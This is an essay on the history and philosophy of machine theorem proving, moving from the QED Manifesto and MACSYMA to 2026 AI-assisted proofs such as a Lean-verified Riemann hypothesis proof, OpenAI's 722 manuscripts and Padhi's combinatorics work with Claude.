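In 1994 an anonymous group published the QED Manifesto, a plan to put all important mathematics into one computer system that would check every entry. The project was based at Argonne, and Dick, in *The Politics of Representation* (2022), names Robert Boyer of the University of Texas as the manifesto's main author. The group complained that researchers had built a "tower of Babel" of incompatible systems and wanted to translate everything into a single "root logic".

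Dick argues that such a system would make mathematics universal by leaving out whatever did not fit. The choice of logic can decide what counts as a proof. For example, the usual proof that some irrational number raised to an irrational power is rational starts with √2 raised to the power √2. If that is rational, the claim is true. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational, so the claim is still true. The proof doesn't show which case holds. It relies on the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false, and some logicians have rejected that law. This argument would not be a proof in a root logic without it.

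Dick contrasts QED with MACSYMA, an algebra system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed from the 1960s to the early 1980s. Joel Moses, one of its leaders, doubted that one set of rules would work for all of mathematics. The team built separate modules for tasks such as factoring and integration, each with its own way of representing expressions. In Dick's account, MACSYMA also constrained its users, who had to learn to write mathematics in forms that suited the computer. Both projects were designed so that people wouldn't need to understand the work the system could do for them.

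The QED group wanted a logic that all practicing mathematicians could accept, but conceded that none existed. Nobody ever built the full system. Later experience suggests that the choice of logic often has more effect on how much work a translation takes than on whether it is possible. In 2021, Anthony Bordg, Lawrence Paulson and Wenda Li encoded schemes, a central idea of modern geometry, in the proof assistant Isabelle, although its logic is weaker than Lean's.

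Dick's broader claim is that encoding mathematics involves decisions about what mathematics is, and this could be true even if all of mathematics can be encoded. Kempe's argument for four neighbors, for example, relies on a picture in which a loop separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. Most readers accept this on sight, but a proof assistant requires a proof of it. Gonthier therefore represented maps as purely combinatorial structures and proved a version of the loop property for them, along with the link back to maps in the plane. Most of the formal proof is about these structures rather than the maps themselves.

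## What the 2026 results do to the argument

Ochigame concluded from Dick's history of AURA that machine proving always needs human insight. At the time, no important theorem proved by machine with limited human guidance contradicted this. Ochigame predicted that if one appeared, perhaps with a proof so obscure that nobody could follow even its outline, mathematicians would debate intensely whether to accept it.

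Three results from 2026 test that lesson. All three came from language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text and code. AURA could only apply its rules to the formulas it had, whereas a language model can propose a strategy and write out an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, though the argument can be wrong.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in counting the primes up to a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Computers had tested trillions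 of these zeros without finding an exception, as Ochigame notes, but mathematicians know that the first exception to a pattern can occur at a very large number. For example, the logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes in every case anyone has calculated directly, but the first known underestimate is near 10^316.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The choice of problem was his, and he had hoped since his student days to work on it eventually. He also chose the starting point, a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related question, about how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. Stepanov's method works in three steps:

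1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero m times over.
2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats.
3. So there are at most d/m solutions.

The repeats make the bound strong. Mathematicians check for them by differentiating the polynomial, but differentiation has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says he combined two ideas from a simpler setting and steered the work toward a similar situation for whole numbers. Claude then proposed imitating the repeats by chaining together a very large number of transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge was amazed, and says Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

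Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so he has a reason to praise it, though few mathematicians would give away credit for this theorem. The historical record is a bigger problem. Winker and Wos wrote the log of their own computer runs in 1978, but Claude drew up the timeline that Alpöge published, and he warned that he was paraphrasing Claude on the parts he knew least about. A historian who wanted to study this proof as Dick studied AURA would need the original conversations with Claude.

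Even so, the guidance was clearly not limited. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes Konstantin Kakaes's report in Quanta Magazine, which describes months of repeated work with an expert in charge. The most famous theorem that AI has helped to prove therefore fits Ochigame's lesson quite well.

The checking was different. Alpöge published no paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released only a formal proof of about 17 million lines in the proof assistant Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

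- The statement was the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separate checking programs accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs of their own that, relative to set theory, they cannot accept a false one.

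People had to read only the first of these closely, and they had done so before the proof existed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check at the University of Waterloo that covered all 175,187 files. Michael Rubinstein ran it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) states that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did too. Although Claude was used to check its own proof, the verdict came from the checking programs, some of which outsiders had written independently, and Rubinstein posted the scripts so that anyone could repeat the run.

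A human-readable proof of the same hypothesis did worse that day. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo wrote by hand. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

The debate that Ochigame predicted was therefore short, at least about whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians had more to say about understanding the proof. According to Torres's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to hold up but thought distilling its ideas would take years. Alpöge himself wrote that he still had to master much of the mathematics. By November 22, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking statements but does not prove any of them outright.

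On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Alpöge had predicted, from a strong intuition, that the argument would become much simpler, probably very soon. Dick's abstract is about this kind of intuition, and Alpöge had it about a proof he did not yet fully understand. Working with Claude may have taught him what to expect of its proofs. He may also have known, as most mathematicians do, that a first proof is usually longer than it needs to be.

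### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 is a harder case for Ochigame. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes 722 papers by an internal model, with progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly one in eleven led to a paper the company released. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

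Mathematicians posed the problems, and someone at OpenAI assembled them. But in a single-prompt run, nobody looked at a failed attempt and suggested a better equation, as Winker and Wos did at Argonne. Trying 4,000 problems and publishing the successes could count as human guidance, but this kind of selection takes no insight into any particular proof. Ochigame's "inevitably" was too strong, unless nearly all of these papers turn out to be wrong.

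OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers the next day because of a sign error, which had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, though about 45% of the 722 did. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, one of the mathematicians who encoded perfectoid spaces, explains how far to trust such code.

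Buzzard's first question is whether the code states the right theorem. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this version, but it accepts the statement itself.

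The OpenAI papers had a simpler problem. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result at all. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but he complained that for many of the papers nobody had done them yet.

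Sometimes a person can hardly check the statement either. The classification of finite simple groups lists every building block of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. A system built by the company Axiom proved it in Lean in 2026. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. This makes sense because a mistake in defining a sporadic group would probably leave a real group off the list, making the statement false and impossible to prove. But a proof could still exist if the definition of "simple group" were too narrow, which is the same danger as with Gonthier's maps.

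On understanding, *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin 2026) quotes mathematicians who advise OpenAI as calling the papers "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning, but only ten for 722 papers.

### Five problems in combinatorics

The fullest 2026 account of how a person and an AI divided the work concerns less famous mathematics. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi 2026) describes work that Jaideep Sai Padhi, of Purdue University, did with Claude from June to August on problems set by Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators. Claude supplied the ideas, the proofs and the code. Padhi decided which problems to attack and when to give up, ran the computations, designed the checks and found many of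 the errors. Padhi's training in mathematics at the time was one university course in multivariable calculus.

One of the problems is about Chomp, a game played on a rectangular bar of chocolate with a poisoned square in the top left corner. On each turn, a player chooses a square and removes everything left in the rectangle between that square and the bar's bottom right corner, including the chosen square. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses. The first player can always win on a bar of more than one square, but usually only one opening bite guarantees a win. The challenge was to find a bar with at least three winning opening bites, and the answer is a bar of 10 rows and 42 columns, which has exactly three.

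Claude also proved that a square bar larger than one square always has an odd number of winning openings, and the argument is easy to follow. The first player can win by biting the second square of the second row, which leaves only the top row and the left column, equally long. Whatever the opponent then takes from one, the first player takes from the other, until only the poison is left for the opponent. Any bite further down the diagonal loses, because the opponent can answer with the second square of the second row and leave the first player with the two equal strips. Flipping the board along its diagonal doesn't change the game, so winning bites off the diagonal come in mirror-image pairs. The winning openings are therefore one bite on the diagonal plus some number of pairs, which makes an odd total.

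So a proof by a language model need not be as hard to read as 17 million lines of Lean, but a wrong proof may look as good as a correct one. Padhi describes Claude's failures as "fluent, plausible, incorrect output". One pattern held for five values in a row and failed at the sixth. Claude had reported such patterns as confidently as identities it had verified exactly. A sign error corrupted two days of results. Claude also got stuck in loops, proposing a new approach that brought back the old obstacle in different notation. Padhi broke these loops by asking for a statement of what would prove each approach wrong. An approach with no such statement was usually an earlier one reworded.

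Here Claude had the ideas and a person raised doubts, whereas at Argonne people had the ideas and the program produced valid deductions, many of them useless.

Dick's word "negotiations" fits this case better than it fits a single AURA search. Padhi describes a cycle of proposal, objection, computation and revision, often repeated many times before a proposal held up, and Claude changed its proposals in response to the objections. It is less clear that the collaboration was necessary. Padhi believes Claude alone would have produced "a confident and substantially incorrect document". That is a reasonable judgment about those two months, but by October OpenAI's model, a different system, was getting most of its results from single prompts.

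### A passing stage or a new division of labor

The answers to the four questions differ from case to case:

| | Who chose the problem | Who searched | Who or what checked | Who understood the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA's predecessor, 1978 | Winker and Wos | Winker and Wos, with the program | The program, and people by hand | Winker and Wos |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Checking programs, on a statement that experts had vetted | Nobody in full at the time of release |
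| OpenAI's papers | OpenAI, from existing open problems | The model | Lean for some papers, readers for others | Left largely to readers |
| Combinatorics problems | Padhi, from Zeilberger's challenges | Claude, with Padhi objecting | Padhi, with code by Claude | Padhi, to an uncertain extent |

On one reading, collaboration was a temporary stage, necessary only because programs were weak. Much of what people did at Argonne was meant to get around the machine's limits, and Winker already expected programs to take over more of the decisions. By October 2026, people had handed over nearly all the decisions between the question and the proof for at least some problems. This makes it harder to treat AURA as a model of how people and machines must always work together, though it doesn't refute Dick's history of AURA in the 1970s and 1980s.

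Another reading is that people have moved to the two ends of the process, where they choose the problem and state it correctly, then check the result and explain it. Much of the 2026 evidence supports this. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accept that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but warn that a rush to formalize all of mathematics would probably do lasting damage. They want that work coordinated and done well, which agrees with Dick's view that encoding mathematics involves decisions about what mathematics is.

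This second reading describes late 2026 well, but it may not last, because AI is starting to do the work at the ends too. Rubinstein and Sutherland had Claude Code run their checks, three AI systems helped with the guide to the Riemann proof, and an AI-generated library supplied the definitions for the classification of finite simple groups. Choosing problems may remain human work for longer, but OpenAI's list of 4,000 suggests that one can get results without choosing very carefully.

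Dick does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 results, and her earlier writing on AI is mostly historical. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dick 2019), an essay in the Harvard Data Science Review, discusses the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that founded the field. She writes that most researchers then followed Newell and Simon in looking for the formal processes behind intelligent human behavior, including mathematics and chess. The Logic Theorist came out of that research program, but Claude did not, since nobody built it by writing down how number theorists think. *Histories of artificial intelligence*, by Ali, Dick and colleagues, treats the field's past as "a genealogy of power", which is a different subject from whether a machine can prove a theorem.

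Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, points out that machines have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, and asks whether they are now better at pure mathematical reasoning too. Few mathematicians had valued arithmetic for its own sake, so they lost little when calculators took it over, but many do value proving things.

What mathematicians would lose depends on what they want from a proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says he cares about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. For that purpose, a checked proof that nobody understands is as good as any other, and people will have little left to do once programs can also be trusted with the definitions. Ochigame observes that for many mathematicians, understanding is "the very point of doing mathematics".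 AI can help them understand a proof, as it helped Rubinstein with his guide, but they still have to study the Riemann proof to understand it.
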